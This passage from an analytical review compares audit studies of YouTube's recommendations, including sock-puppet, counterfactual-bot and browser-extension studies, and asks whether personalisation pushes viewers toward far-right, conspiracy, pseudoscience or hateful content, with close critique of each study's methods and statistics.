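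Once the viewing began, YouTube became twice as likely to show the far-right account extreme content and 1.39 times as likely to show it fringe content. It was 2.96 times less likely to show extreme content to the apolitical account and 3.23 times less likely to show it to the idle one. Whittaker and colleagues do not say exactly what each ratio compares, but on any reading the far-right account was shown much more extreme content than the others. YouTube also placed extreme videos higher than moderate ones on that account's homepage, at median positions of 5 and 10 out of 18.

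All three accounts had the same subscriptions, so subscriptions cannot explain the gap. But much of the extra extreme content may have come from the ten far-right channels the account was already watching, as it did on the homepages of the puppets that Liu and colleagues trained on Alt-right videos. Whittaker and colleagues do not separate familiar channels from new ones. Each treatment also had only one account, so the experiment did not measure how much two accounts with the same history would differ.

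The Reddit experiment used the same three treatments, with discussion groups in place of channels. Interacting with far-right posts did not significantly increase the number of extreme or fringe posts in the account's feed. This is weak evidence for extreme posts, because only 30 of the 2,100 posts were extreme. That is an average of five per account per week, and a doubling to ten could easily arise by chance. Fringe posts provide a better test because there were 416 of them.

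On Gab, a loosely moderated social network, the researchers compared the "Popular", "Controversial" and "Latest" timelines without giving any account a history. They found no significant promotion of extreme posts. In their summary, they write that YouTube amplifies extreme content while Reddit and Gab do not, but the Gab comparison did not test personalisation.

### Fifteen conspiracy videos

Schellingerhout, Beraldo and Marx (2023), in *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, measured how much viewing it takes to change a homepage. In May 2021 they created 20 Google accounts, using prepaid SIM cards to pass the phone checks, and had a bot watch 15 videos on each. They recorded the top 20 homepage recommendations after every video and used a classifier to identify conspiracy content among them.

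Five bots followed each of four strategies. The baseline bots watched random videos that were not about conspiracies, and a second group watched random conspiracy videos. The other ten started with five conspiracy videos and then repeatedly picked the most conspiratorial-looking video that YouTube recommended. Five of them picked from the up-next list and five from the homepage.

The table gives the share of homepage recommendations that the classifier labelled as conspiracy content. The averages are calculated from the ratios and differences in the paper.

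| Viewing strategy | Average share | Ratio to baseline | Clear difference after | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no conspiracies | 7% | 1 | | No trend |
| Random conspiracy videos | 25% | 3.8 | 6 videos | Rose to 42% |
| From the up-next list | 32% | 4.8 | 4 videos | Peaked at 46%, then about 35% |
| From the homepage | 42% | 6.3 | 4 videos | Between 46% and 60% |

All three conspiracy strategies differed significantly from the baseline. The differences in percentage points are more reliable than the ratios, which are calculated by dividing by the baseline's 7 percent. Most of that 7 percent could be false alarms, because the classifier made roughly one error in ten in testing.

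The ranking of the three conspiracy strategies is much less certain. Only the difference between the homepage strategy and the random one reached statistical significance, and Schellingerhout and colleagues say they cannot draw definite conclusions from it. The random videos came from a collection dating back to 2017, while the other bots could choose newer ones from YouTube's suggestions, and YouTube may have had more to recommend beside a recent video. The homepage bots also always chose the most conspiratorial video from the same list that the researchers were measuring, so some reinforcement was built into the rule.

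In a second experiment, each of the 15 conspiracy bots watched 15 ordinary videos. The conspiracy share of their homepages fell slowly and mostly stayed significantly above the baseline. Schellingerhout and colleagues conclude that the preference is harder to undo than to create. But by the end, half of each bot's history was still videos chosen for their conspiracy content. A system that gave every past video equal weight would also have kept recommending such videos, so the slow decline does not necessarily mean that YouTube favours them.

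### A hundred thousand partisan browsers

Both of these experiments are limited by their small number of accounts. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) removed that limit in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* by training 100,000 sock puppets, which were browsers with cookies instead of accounts.

The researchers needed a way to place individual videos on a political scale. They looked up who had shared each video on Twitter, and counted how many well-known left-wing accounts (L) and right-wing accounts (R) those people followed. The video's slant is

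slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

If the people who shared a video follow 30 of the right-wing accounts and 10 of the left-wing ones, the video's slant is (30 − 10) ÷ 40, or +0.5. The scale runs from −1 to +1. Videos below −0.6 count as very left and those at +0.6 or above as very right, with left, centre and right in between.

Each puppet watched 100 random videos from one of the five categories, for 30 seconds each. The videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists. A "very right" history therefore consists of strongly partisan political videos, and is very different from the white-nationalist histories that Liu and colleagues built. The slant measures a video's audience rather than its message, so a calm interview that only conservatives share counts as very right.

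After training the puppets, the researchers collected each one's homepage. The table shows the percentage of recommendations in the puppet's own category, on its own side of politics and on the opposite side.

| Training | Recommendations counted | Own category | Own side in total | Opposite side in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | First on the homepage | 58.0 | 77.0 | 16.2 |
| Very left | First eight | 33.6 | 57.2 | 23.0 |
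| Very right | First on the homepage | 65.5 | 81.7 | 8.3 |
| Very right | First eight | 48.0 | 68.7 | 14.3 |

The homepage clearly reflected the training, more so on the right than on the left, but every group still saw some videos from the other side. Puppets trained on centrist videos received a very right video in first place 24.1 percent of the time. Training on very right videos instead raised that share by 41 percentage points.

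Haroon and colleagues used the centre-trained puppets as their baseline, and their main comparisons include no untrained puppets. The audit can therefore show how the effects of different political histories compare, but it cannot fill the top row of the two-by-two table, which is for a viewer with no history. The centre-trained puppets had also watched 100 political videos, which could have raised or lowered the number of extreme suggestions they received compared with a clean browser. These comparisons would not show such an effect.

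### Following the trail for twenty videos

Next, every puppet opened a random political video, the seed, and followed the up-next recommendation 20 times. Haroon and colleagues divided the share of very right videos at each step by their share among the seeds. For very right puppets, this ratio was 1.7 after one step and 1.37 after 20. If 20 percent of the seeds were very right, for example, the share would be 34 percent after one step and 27 percent after 20.

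This increase came at the first step, when the puppets moved from a seed video that the researchers had picked at random to one that YouTube had picked, although the paper describes it as an increase in congenial recommendations deeper in the trail. The ratio was lower at the end of the trail than after one step, which is hard to reconcile with a gradual move into partisan content. The share of very left videos stayed roughly stable for very left puppets.

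The videos also did not become much more extreme. The average slant of the very right videos that very right puppets watched went from +0.77 to +0.79, and the equivalent figure on the left went from −0.75 to −0.79. With so many puppets, even these shifts were statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues consider them too small to matter. The measure includes only videos in the puppet's own category, so it would not capture a right-trained puppet's move to very right videos.

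The study's preprint, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), reports the same numbers of puppets and videos as the published paper but some quite different results, so the team apparently scored the same crawl twice. In the preprint, the average slants moved from +0.78 to +0.83 and from −0.80 to −0.86, and the researchers called the recommendations "increasingly radical". They also found that centre-trained puppets saw more left-leaning than right-leaning videos on their trails. The published paper argues that YouTube has a right-wing bias, partly because centre-trained puppets received more right-leaning videos. Some of that evidence concerns homepages rather than trails, but in the preprint the typical video on those puppets' homepages also leaned very slightly left. Conclusions about small shifts or a slight political tilt therefore seem to depend on how the team calculated slant, but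 both versions show large differences between homepages.

### The history and the starting video apart

The preprint also includes a comparison, left out of the published paper's main text, that bears directly on the choice between personalised and non-personalised recommendations. The team started some trails from seed videos that matched the puppet's training and others from centrist seed videos. In the centrist trails, every puppet started from the same kind of video, so only the histories differed.

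They compared each group with the centre-trained puppets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. To calculate it, one takes the share of videos below a given slant in each of two groups, finds the difference, and repeats this at every slant. The statistic is the largest difference. In percentage points, and with the published paper's names for the groups, the results were:

| Training | Homepage | Up next, matching seed | Up next, centrist seed |
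|---|---|---|---|
| Very left | 14.4 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| Left | 7.8 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| Right | 10.9 | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| Very right | 20.6 | 22.8 | 6.0 |

When both the viewing history and the seed video were very right, the largest gap in the distribution was 22.8 points. With a centrist seed, the same history moved the distribution by at most 6.0 points, and the drop was even steeper for the other groups. Up-next recommendations evidently depended much more on the starting video, or on that video and the history together, than on the history alone.

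The seed effect and the history effect cannot be cleanly separated in these figures. The largest gap can occur at a different slant in each comparison, so subtracting 6.0 from 22.8 does not give the effect of the seed. The preprint does not report what centre-trained puppets received after a very right seed, which would help. Each trail also covers up to 20 videos, and the videos watched along the way become part of the puppet's history. Still, the result fits what Liu and colleagues found beside a fixed Alt-right video.

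### A small share of suggestions and a third of the viewers

Slant is a weak measure of extremism, so Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations from 4,150 "problematic" channels. These came from lists compiled by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev. Most studies would count the Alt-right, white identitarian, conspiracy and QAnon channels as extreme. (QAnon is a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of powerful child abusers.) But the category also includes the Intellectual Dark Web, socialists, religious conservatives and critics of "social justice" politics, so a puppet that was recommended a Joe Rogan interview would count as exposed to a problematic channel.

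None of these channels appeared in the training. On average, they supplied 1.2 percent of up-next recommendations at the first step and 2.5 percent at the tenth, after which the share declined. The decline may not be real, because the researchers probably missed more problematic channels later in the trails. Their two source lists covered 37.9 percent of the channels, including harmless ones, at the first step but only 21.6 percent at the twentieth.

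Over the whole trail, the totals for each group were as follows, with the shares calculated from the paper's counts.

| Training | Problematic recommendations | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Very left | 17,374 | 1.05% |
| Left | 15,132 | 0.93% |
| Centre | 16,101 | 1.01% |
| Right | 19,239 | 1.23% |
| Very right | 22,146 | 1.44% |

Together these come to 1.13 percent. This is slightly below the 1.2 percent the paper gives for the first step, which has the lowest rate, so the totals probably include some recommendations the step-by-step figures leave out. The groups are similar enough in size for the comparison to hold. Very right puppets received problematic recommendations about 1.4 times as often as centre-trained puppets, a difference of less than half a percentage point.

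In the same data, an average of 36.1 percent of the puppets met at least one problematic recommendation along the trail. The share was 40 percent for the very right puppets and 32 percent for the left and centre ones. These shares are much higher than the 1 or 2 percent of recommendations that were problematic because each puppet saw many recommendations. Someone who sees 20 suggestions, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being problematic, has a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰), and that chance approaches 100 percent as the trail gets longer.

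A minority of the puppets received all the problematic recommendations. There were about 90,000 of these recommendations, or 0.9 per puppet. If YouTube had distributed them at random, about 59 percent of puppets would have received at least one. Only 36.1 percent did, and those puppets received about 2.5 each on average. The share of puppets affected also levelled off around the tenth step, although YouTube kept recommending problematic channels, so most of the later recommendations must have gone to puppets that had already received one. One would expect this pattern if problematic videos lead to others like them, whether through the links between videos or through the puppet's growing history.

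The most useful comparison for choosing between the two explanations is between the centrist and strongly right-wing histories. The chance of encountering a problematic channel was 32 percent with a centrist history and 40 percent with a strongly right-wing one, so accounts with a centrist history already faced four fifths of the risk. Some of that 32 percent may come from links that anyone would see around political videos, and some from having watched 100 political videos of any kind. An untrained group starting from the same seeds would have separated these two effects.

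Haroon and colleagues ran two smaller checks with other viewing histories. In the first, they trained just over 30 puppets only on MSNBC and as many only on Fox News. The first homepage recommendation almost always came from the same side of politics as the channel watched, but only 23 of the 184 recommendations to the MSNBC puppets and 21 of the 176 to the Fox puppets came from that channel itself. YouTube had evidently generalised from one outlet to its political side. In the second check, puppets watched a balanced mixture of 40 percent very left, 20 percent centre and 40 percent very right videos. Their homepages leaned heavily to the right, and their trails also led to a growing share of problematic channels.

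### Pseudoscience with and without a history

For their audit in December 2020, Papadamou and colleagues ran three Google accounts alongside a browser with no account or viewing history. All three accounts had the same age and gender, and each was trained on 100 videos: science for the first, pseudoscience for the second and both for the third. To find out how much training was necessary, the researchers had first checked the suggestions beside the same video after each video watched. After 22 videos, no new suggestions appeared.

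The researchers collected homepages and the results of searches for four topics: Covid-19, vaccines, masks and the flat earth. They also took random walks of five steps through the top ten up-next suggestions, starting from a search result. A classifier flagged likely pseudoscience and one of the researchers checked every flagged video. Averaged over the topics, the share of different videos that were pseudoscience, in percent, was:

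| Place | No history | Science history | Mixed history | Pseudoscience history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homepage | 1.9 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 9.8 |
| Search results | 9.8 | 6.6 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
| Up-next walks | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.6 |

A pseudoscience history raised the share of pseudoscience videos by 7.9 percentage points on the homepage, 2.4 on the walks and 1.1 in search. The political audits also found the largest effect on the homepage. Flat earth was the topic with the highest rates on the walks, at 7.1 percent for the pseudoscience account and 3.1 percent for the browser with no history. When the team repeated the walks in April and May 2021, the pseudoscience account again received more pseudoscience videos than the two other accounts.

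Search produced the most pseudoscience and showed the smallest effect of history, as might be expected with queries like "flat earth". The science account saw less pseudoscience in search than the browser without a history, so its history seems to have reduced exposure here. But the counts are very small. For masks, the science account's 4.8 percent was one video in 21, and the pseudoscience account's 9.5 percent was two in 21.

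Missed videos could also distort the ratios on the walks. When the researchers checked a sample of the videos that the classifier had labelled harmless, 2 percent were wrongly labelled. Adding 2 percent of the unflagged videos to each side would raise the rate with a history from 3.6 to about 5.5 percent, and the rate without one from 1.2 to about 3.2 percent. The gap in percentage points would barely change, but the rate with a history would no longer be three times the rate without one. The researchers also used only one account for each history, so nobody knows how much two accounts with identical training would have differed.

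### Religious hatred in Arabic

In *Deradicalizing YouTube*, Albadi, Kurdi and Mishra (2022) appear to report a large effect of viewing history on a topic much closer to extremism, Arabic videos that incite hatred, discrimination or violence against people because of their religion or lack of one. They write that personalisation raises the risk of a hateful recommendation by 46 percent.

The researchers created eight Google accounts, one for each combination of Sunni or Shia, radical or moderate, and male or female. To choose what the accounts would watch, they asked eleven Sunni and Shia acquaintances to name clerics who preached coexistence and clerics who promoted jihad or other extreme ideas, then checked the clerics' videos or books themselves. Two of the researchers watched by hand, in half-hour sessions over nine weeks, until each account had 4.5 hours of history. They then used each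 account to search for five religious groups and collected the top ten recommendations beside every result.

Of the 4,000 recommendations, 30.45 percent were hateful, according to a classifier that was 76 percent accurate. The figure without personalisation was 20.80 percent, which gives the 46 percent increase. For the non-personalised figure, Albadi and colleagues used YouTube's programming interface to collect the top four recommendations beside 3,000 other videos, which they had found with 208 search terms covering six groups. They counted each recommended video once in that sample, whereas the 4,000 recommendations apparently include repeats. The starting videos and the length of the list differed as well as the history, so the 46 percent increase does not isolate the effect of history.

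The choice of starting videos alone could account for a gap of this size. Across the eight accounts, 43.4 percent of the recommendations beside videos about Shia Muslims were hateful, compared with 15.9 percent beside videos about Jews, so a slightly different mix of starting videos would move the average by several points.

Comparing the accounts with each other is safer, because they all went through the same procedure. Radical Shia accounts received hateful recommendations 33.9 percent of the time and moderate Shia accounts 26.3 percent, a statistically significant difference. Albadi and colleagues report no effect of ideology for Sunni accounts, and their totals imply that the radical ones received slightly fewer hateful recommendations than the moderate ones (29.8 against 31.8 percent). They suggest that the line between radical and moderate preaching may be less clear among Sunnis.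 Across all eight accounts, the rate was 2.8 percentage points higher with radical viewing, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Male Sunni accounts also received more hateful recommendations than female ones (33.1 percent against 28.5 percent). But one researcher watched videos for all the male accounts and another for all the female ones, and they did not always pick the same videos. The gap could come from those choices rather than the gender setting.

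### Anger beside an angry video

Habib and Nithyanand (2025), in *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions*, separate the effect of a viewer's history from that of the current video more deliberately. They gave sock puppets emotional preferences, such as for anger or grievance, and had them choose matching recommendations. Control puppets had no such preference. The researchers then compared personalised recommendations with "contextual" ones, which YouTube makes from the current video without any watch history.

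Contextual suggestions often matched the account's preference better than personalised ones did, contrary to what the researchers expected. A newcomer who opened an angry video could therefore see at least as much angry material beside it as a viewer with a long history of choosing angry videos. This might be because a viewer's other interests dilute the personalised suggestions.

History still had an effect elsewhere. YouTube recommended more angry and aggrieved videos to puppets that chose them than to the controls, and the difference grew over time. Habib and Nithyanand also tested the puppets on videos not selected for emotional tone, and report that the reinforcement persisted across contexts. A history therefore seems to matter beside a neutral video but to have little effect, or even a negative one, beside a video that already matches the preference. This reverses the invented example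 that introduced the two-by-two table, where history added most beside the extreme seed.

The study counts angry videos whether or not they are extremist, so an angry video about a football referee would be included. It is useful because it tests the mechanism that the extremism audits mostly do not isolate.

### Pure diets and obedient viewers

One objection to all these audits is that real users don't typically watch YouTube this way. A bot that has watched 15 conspiracy videos and nothing else gives the recommendation system only one interest to work with, whereas a person might have watched the same 15 among hundreds of videos about cars and cooking.

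Schellingerhout and colleagues acknowledge that their bots' lack of other interests might explain why the bots' homepages changed so quickly and stayed changed for so long, but they argue that a worrying result in an artificial setting is still worth knowing about. Albadi and colleagues likewise concede that real people do not watch only religious videos, although they consider nine weeks of manual viewing more realistic than a bot's single session.

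Papadamou and colleagues found that a history of only pseudoscience added 7.9 points to the homepage share, while a history that also included science added 2.5. This suggests, roughly, that mixing in science removed about two thirds of the effect, and most people's viewing is probably far more mixed than that. The balanced puppets that Haroon and colleagues trained don't show the effect of more varied viewing, since they watched both left and right videos but nothing except politics.

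Bots also follow a fixed rule instead of choosing videos as people do. Every puppet in Haroon and colleagues' trails accepted the next video 20 times in a row. The researchers say this shows what would happen if users followed the recommendations, and that they have no data on what users actually click. They add that recommendations account for over 70 percent of viewing on YouTube. But someone who picks only one suggestion out of 20 also contributes to that figure, so it is not evidence that people accept whatever comes next.

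Habib and Nithyanand make the same criticism of fixed paths and random walks, so they gave their puppets preferences to act on. Schellingerhout and colleagues similarly told bots to look for the most conspiratorial video. Such a bot resembles a determined enthusiast more than a passive viewer. The videos it watches therefore reflect both YouTube's recommendations and the preference the researchers gave it, which audits with bots were supposed to separate.

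Most of these simplifications exaggerate the effect of a history, so the small effects are more informative than the large ones. If watching 100 strongly partisan videos and following 20 recommendations barely changed the average slant, a distracted person with mixed tastes is unlikely to see a much larger change. The rise from 7 to 42 percent in the conspiracy experiment is better read as an upper limit on the effect of watching 15 videos.

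The short viewing times in the largest audit work in the opposite direction. Its puppets watched each training video for only 30 seconds. YouTube's ranking depends partly on expected watch time, so leaving a ten-minute video after half a minute may count as a sign that the viewer disliked it. Those puppets had also watched no problematic channels before the trails began, so their trails are weak evidence about people who already watch such channels. The far-right account used by Whittaker and colleagues and the Alt-right puppets used by Liu and colleagues are better evidence about those people, and in both cases the homepage filled with more of the same kind of content.

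## Bots that copy real viewers and then follow only recommendations

Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their bots realistic histories by having them replay videos real people had watched. The researchers could then test whether those people would have watched more partisan videos by following only YouTube's recommendations than they did by choosing for themselves.

Counting clicks on recommendations does not show how much viewing the recommender causes, because people would have found many of the same things anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. That click would be counted as the recommender's effect, but the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Panel studies, which record real people's viewing, have the same problem.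 Bot audits show where recommendations lead, but not what a real person would have chosen instead.

### Four copies of one viewer

Each run used four bots logged in to Google accounts. In the learning phase, all four watched 60 videos that one real person had watched, in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot.

For the next 60 videos, the bots followed different rules. The control bot continued with the videos that the real person had gone on to watch. The second bot always took the first video in the up-next list, the third picked at random from the top 30 videos in that list, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers then compared the videos the bots had watched:

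gap = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of a recommendation-following bot's videos

If a right-wing viewer's own videos average 0.15 on the partisanship scale and the recommended ones average 0.05, the gap is 0.10. Hosseinmardi and colleagues call this gap the user's preference. A negative gap would mean that the recommended videos were further to the right than the viewer's own.

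The bots copied people's timing as well as their choices. They watched each video for half as long as the person had, up to ten minutes, and also halved the pauses between videos. This fitted several months of viewing into two or three days. The researchers doubt that the faster pace changed YouTube's response, but could not rule it out.

Even identical bots receive somewhat different recommendations. In pilot runs for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021), bots with the same settings had only about 70 percent of their recommended videos in common. Hosseinmardi and colleagues therefore planned three runs for each viewing history. They completed an average of 2.61 runs per history, which produced 1,304 sequences of 120 videos.

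### Whose viewing the bots copied

The histories came from a panel run by the research company Nielsen, which recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 people in the United States from October 2021 to December 2022. Of these, 4,583 had watched at least 140 YouTube videos. The researchers divided these people's viewing into 24,871 stretches of 120 videos, about half of which included at least a minute of news. They used software to group the stretches by the political mix of the news in them. About two thirds were almost entirely centrist, and just over 1 percent were heavy on far-right channels.

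The experiment used 32 centrist stretches and 93 far-right ones. Of the far-right stretches, 35 had a low share of far-right videos, 41 a medium share and 17 a high share. The paper calls each stretch a "focal user", but the whole pool of far-right stretches came from only 90 people, so some people must appear more than once. The results for the high-share group may therefore depend on fewer than 17 people.

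The researchers grouped the stretches using only the first 60 videos, so they could not select people for what they watched later. This probably worked against their conclusion, because people selected for an unusually partisan 60 videos are likely to watch somewhat milder ones afterwards, which would bring the control bot closer to the others.

The panel did not cover phones, where people may watch differently. The bots ran in early 2023, after YouTube's 2019 changes. Nobody can rerun the test on the older system, so Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period since those changes. Their results therefore cannot show whether Tufekci was right about YouTube in 2018.

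### How the researchers scored partisanship

The partisanship scores came from *Tube2Vec* (Boesinger, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), which derived a channel's political position from the Reddit communities that shared links to it. Each community has a position on a left–right scale, and a channel's score is the average of those positions, weighted by how often each community mentioned the channel. For example, if 80 percent of a channel's mentions came from a community at +0.20 and 20 percent from one at −0.05, its score would be 0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 0.05, or +0.15.

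Scores average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.08. Hosseinmardi and colleagues counted channels within 0.08 of zero as centrist, those from 0.08 to 0.16 as right, and those above 0.16 as far right, with matching categories on the left. They gave each video its channel's score. About 20 percent of the videos had no score, and they left these out of the main analysis.

"Far right" in this study therefore means that a channel's links circulate in strongly right-leaning communities. A channel that only opposes gun control could qualify, while a white-nationalist channel that few Reddit users link to might have no score. This definition of extreme content is much looser than the Alt-right label in the audit by Liu and colleagues.

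The scores are also only moderately accurate. Boesinger and colleagues compared them with existing political labels for 113 channels and found a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they asked crowd workers to compare 100 news and politics channels, the correlation was only 0.38. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite agreement of over 80 percent with crowd workers as a sign that the scores are robust. But Boesinger and colleagues found agreement that high in a task where workers picked the odd one out of three channels, which does not test partisanship.

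### Milder than the viewers' own choices

For centrist viewers, all four bots watched videos with an average partisanship score close to zero. The differences between the control bot and the others had an effect size below 0.2, which Hosseinmardi and colleagues describe as small. For far-right viewers, all three recommendation-following bots watched less partisan videos than the control bot did, and the gap grew with the share of far-right videos in the person's history.

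The researchers also fitted a regression to find out what the gap depended on. The table gives the main results on the partisanship scale.

| | First in up-next list | Random from up-next list | Random from homepage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline gap | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Change per far-right video in the learning phase | +0.003 | +0.003 | +0.002 |
| Change per centrist video in the learning phase | −0.001 | +0.001 | −0.001 |
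| Change per further video watched | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

If one viewer's learning phase contained 20 more far-right videos than another's, the model predicts that the first viewer's gap would be 0.04 to 0.06 larger, or half to three quarters of a standard deviation. So the people with the most partisan histories differed most from the bots that followed YouTube's suggestions.

The baseline gaps are harder to interpret. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat them as evidence of a general moderating effect. But unless they centred the other variables, a baseline gap is the gap for a viewer who had watched no centrist, right or far-right videos, which fits hardly anyone in the experiment. The model also explains only 3 to 7 percent of the variation in the gap, so it predicts the gap poorly for any single viewer or video.

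The last row shows no significant trend in the gap from one video to the next. If the "rabbit hole" claim were right and the recommendations had become steadily more partisan than the person's own viewing, the gap would have shrunk with each video. Rounding in the table could hide a small trend, since a change of 0.0004 per video would appear as 0.000 but add up to 0.024 over 60 videos, nearly as much as the baseline gap for the first up-next video.

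The homepage led to the least partisan viewing, although it depends most on watch history. This may be because real histories include interests besides politics, which can reduce the share of political videos on the homepage.

"Less partisan" may mean that the bots watched less politics rather than more moderate politics, because a music channel and a centrist news channel can both score near zero. Videos from opposite sides also cancel out in the average.

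The researchers found similar results for viewers of mostly far-left videos, and when they replaced the partisanship score with a measure of how far channels present themselves as anti-establishment. They also repeated the test for the 17 heaviest far-right histories after subscribing the bots to each person's three most-visited channels, with similar results. This check is useful because YouTube does not demote borderline videos for subscribers.

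Hosseinmardi and colleagues also tested whether YouTube overreacts when someone watches several far-right videos close together. Earlier research had found that people who do this go on to watch more partisan videos, but could not show whether their tastes or YouTube's recommendations had changed. After these bursts, the gap between the real viewers' partisan viewing and the bots' was generally larger, so the viewers watched more partisan videos than recommendations alone would have given them. This suggests that a burst mainly reflects the person's own growing interest.

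### Two baselines for the same recommendations

These results do not necessarily contradict the audits that found biased recommendations, including the one in which Haroon and colleagues trained partisan browsers. Those audits compare one viewer's recommendations with another's, while Hosseinmardi and colleagues compare a person's recommendations with that person's own viewing.

Here is an invented example. YouTube recommends extreme videos 2 percent of the time to an anonymous viewer and 10 percent of the time to Dan, who has watched a lot of them. When Dan chooses for himself, 25 percent of the videos he watches are extreme.

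- Compared with the anonymous viewer, Dan gets 8 points more extreme content (10 − 2), so personalisation has raised his exposure.
- Compared with his own viewing, his recommendations contain 15 points less (10 − 25), so following them blindly would make his viewing milder.

Both findings are correct. YouTube looks like a radicalising influence if an audit reports only the first, and a moderating one if it reports only the second. The second finding also depends on how much extreme content the person chooses. If only 5 percent of the videos Dan chose were extreme, the same recommendations would lead him toward more extreme viewing.

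An anonymous viewer is the relevant baseline for comparing personalised and non-personalised recommendations. The counterfactual bots experiment did not include one, so it does not measure how much of Dan's 10 percent comes from his history and how much from links that anyone would see. It tests whether the recommendations are more partisan than the people who receive them.

Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to show how one system can produce both kinds of result. Two of them also worked on the counterfactual bots. The simulation had 600 users, 600 items on five political topics from far left to far right, and a recommender that used collaborative filtering. Far-left and far-right items appealed strongly to only a few users.

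When users picked at random from the suggestions, as many audit bots do, the recommendations shifted toward the extremes. For users who started with one far-right item, the far-right share rose from about 13 to 17 percent over 20 steps. When users picked according to their own tastes, they chose extreme items no more often, and on average less often, than they would have from the whole catalogue. Auditors would therefore conclude from the first test that the system promotes extreme content and from the second that it reduces it.

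The simulation shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that YouTube works this way. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran it with a single set of parameters and describe it as something like an existence proof.

### Recommendations inside the copied histories

The simulation's baseline was a user who chooses without a recommender. The control bot only approximates that baseline, because it copies what a person watched on YouTube, where recommendations were already influencing their choices.

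Suppose 20 percent of the videos YouTube suggests to someone are far-right, and the person clicks only on those. All of their viewing is then far-right and comes from recommendations. A bot that picks at random from the same suggestions would watch far-right videos 20 percent of the time. The method attributes the other 80 percentage points to the person's preference. That is fair in that the person chose the videos, but they might never have found them without the recommendations.

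The experiment is therefore good evidence that following recommendations indiscriminately does not lead to the viewing habits of heavy partisans. It is much weaker evidence that heavy partisans would have watched the same videos on a site without recommendations.

Earlier recommendations cause a similar problem. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that a user's history is shaped by what the platform recommended before. If YouTube's suggestions led someone to a far-right channel in 2018 and they were still watching it in 2022, the control bot would copy that habit, and the researchers would count it as the person's own preference, because replaying 60 videos cannot show how the person came to like them.

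In their own audit of the social network X, Morosini and colleagues used AI agents and wrote each agent's personality and politics before it had any contact with the platform. The agents' tastes therefore could not have come from earlier recommendations on X, but they were also not the tastes of real people.

### Switching from partisan to moderate videos

In their second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested how long YouTube's recommendations keep reflecting a preference after the viewer abandons it. They used 44 of the medium and high far-right histories. Some bots watched 30 videos from one of these histories and others watched 120. The bots then switched to videos from a randomly chosen centrist viewer's history, while the researchers recorded the up-next list and the homepage at every step.

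In the first comparison, one bot switched to moderate videos after 30 far-right ones, while another carried on with the far-right history. Within roughly 30 moderate videos, the first bot's up-next list was indistinguishable from a centrist viewer's, and far-right videos disappeared from it after 30 to 40. The other bot's list stayed almost as partisan as before.

The homepage was less partisan to begin with. Its average score also became roughly neutral after about 30 moderate videos, but a few far-right videos still appeared there after 90.

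The second comparison tested whether the effect of a longer history takes longer to fade. In the up-next list, partisanship fell at the same rate after 120 far-right videos as after 30. On the homepage, the longer history slowed the decline, and average partisanship was still higher after 90 moderate videos.

The up-next list must depend mainly on the current video, recent videos or both. After 30 moderate videos, the history of a bot that started with 30 far-right videos is 50 percent far-right (30 of 60), while that of a bot that started with 120 is 80 percent far-right (120 of 150). If the list gave every past video equal weight, the second bot's list should have stayed partisan for much longer, but it did not. Older videos seem to count for more on the homepage.

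The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the current video from that of recent ones, because the bots changed both at once. If only the current video mattered, the up-next list should have become centrist as soon as a bot switched to moderate videos, but it took about 30 videos, so recent history probably has some influence too.

Liu and colleagues provide the missing comparison, because they always recorded the up-next list beside the same video. When their bots watched neutral news to try to get rid of a topic, the topic's share of the homepage fell by an average of 38 percent, while its share of the up-next list fell by an average of only 1 percent. The second average combines a steep fall for antitheism with small rises for the other three topics. These averages are rough, but they suggest that the up-next list in the switching experiment cleared so quickly largely because the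 bots had stopped opening partisan videos.

Tomlein and colleagues found a similar reversal for one conspiracy theory in March 2021. After their bots watched 40 videos promoting conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September, the share of promoting videos in the top ten recommendations rose from 14 to 43 percent. After the bots watched 40 debunking videos, the share fell to 13 percent in the recommendations beside a debunking video. Of the five conspiracy topics tested, only this one and vaccines showed a significantly worse mix of recommendations after the promoting videos.

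The up-next list is therefore unlikely to be a lasting problem for someone who loses interest in far-right videos and opens other videos instead. The homepage is more likely to lead them back, because it continues to suggest a few far-right videos, and clicking on one would bring up its own list of suggestions beside it.

How many days this takes is unknown. The bots got through months of viewing in two or three days, so the experiment measures the change only in videos watched. A preference might also fade or persist while a person is away from YouTube. Chouaki and colleagues plan to study this for people who read news on other sites, by varying the time between reading and the next visit to YouTube.

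## What real users are recommended and what they click

Bots click by fixed rules, so researchers have to record real viewers to find out what YouTube recommends to people with their own histories, subscriptions and tastes, and which recommendations they click.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) used a browser extension to log the pages people visited and save a copy of each YouTube video page, including the suggestions beside the video. They offered it to Chrome and Firefox users among 4,000 Americans who had answered a survey by the polling company YouGov, and 1,181 people installed it. The extension collected data from 21 July to 31 December 2020. The researchers deliberately over-recruited heavy YouTube users and people with high levels of racial resentment or hostility to women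 for the survey, so they weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

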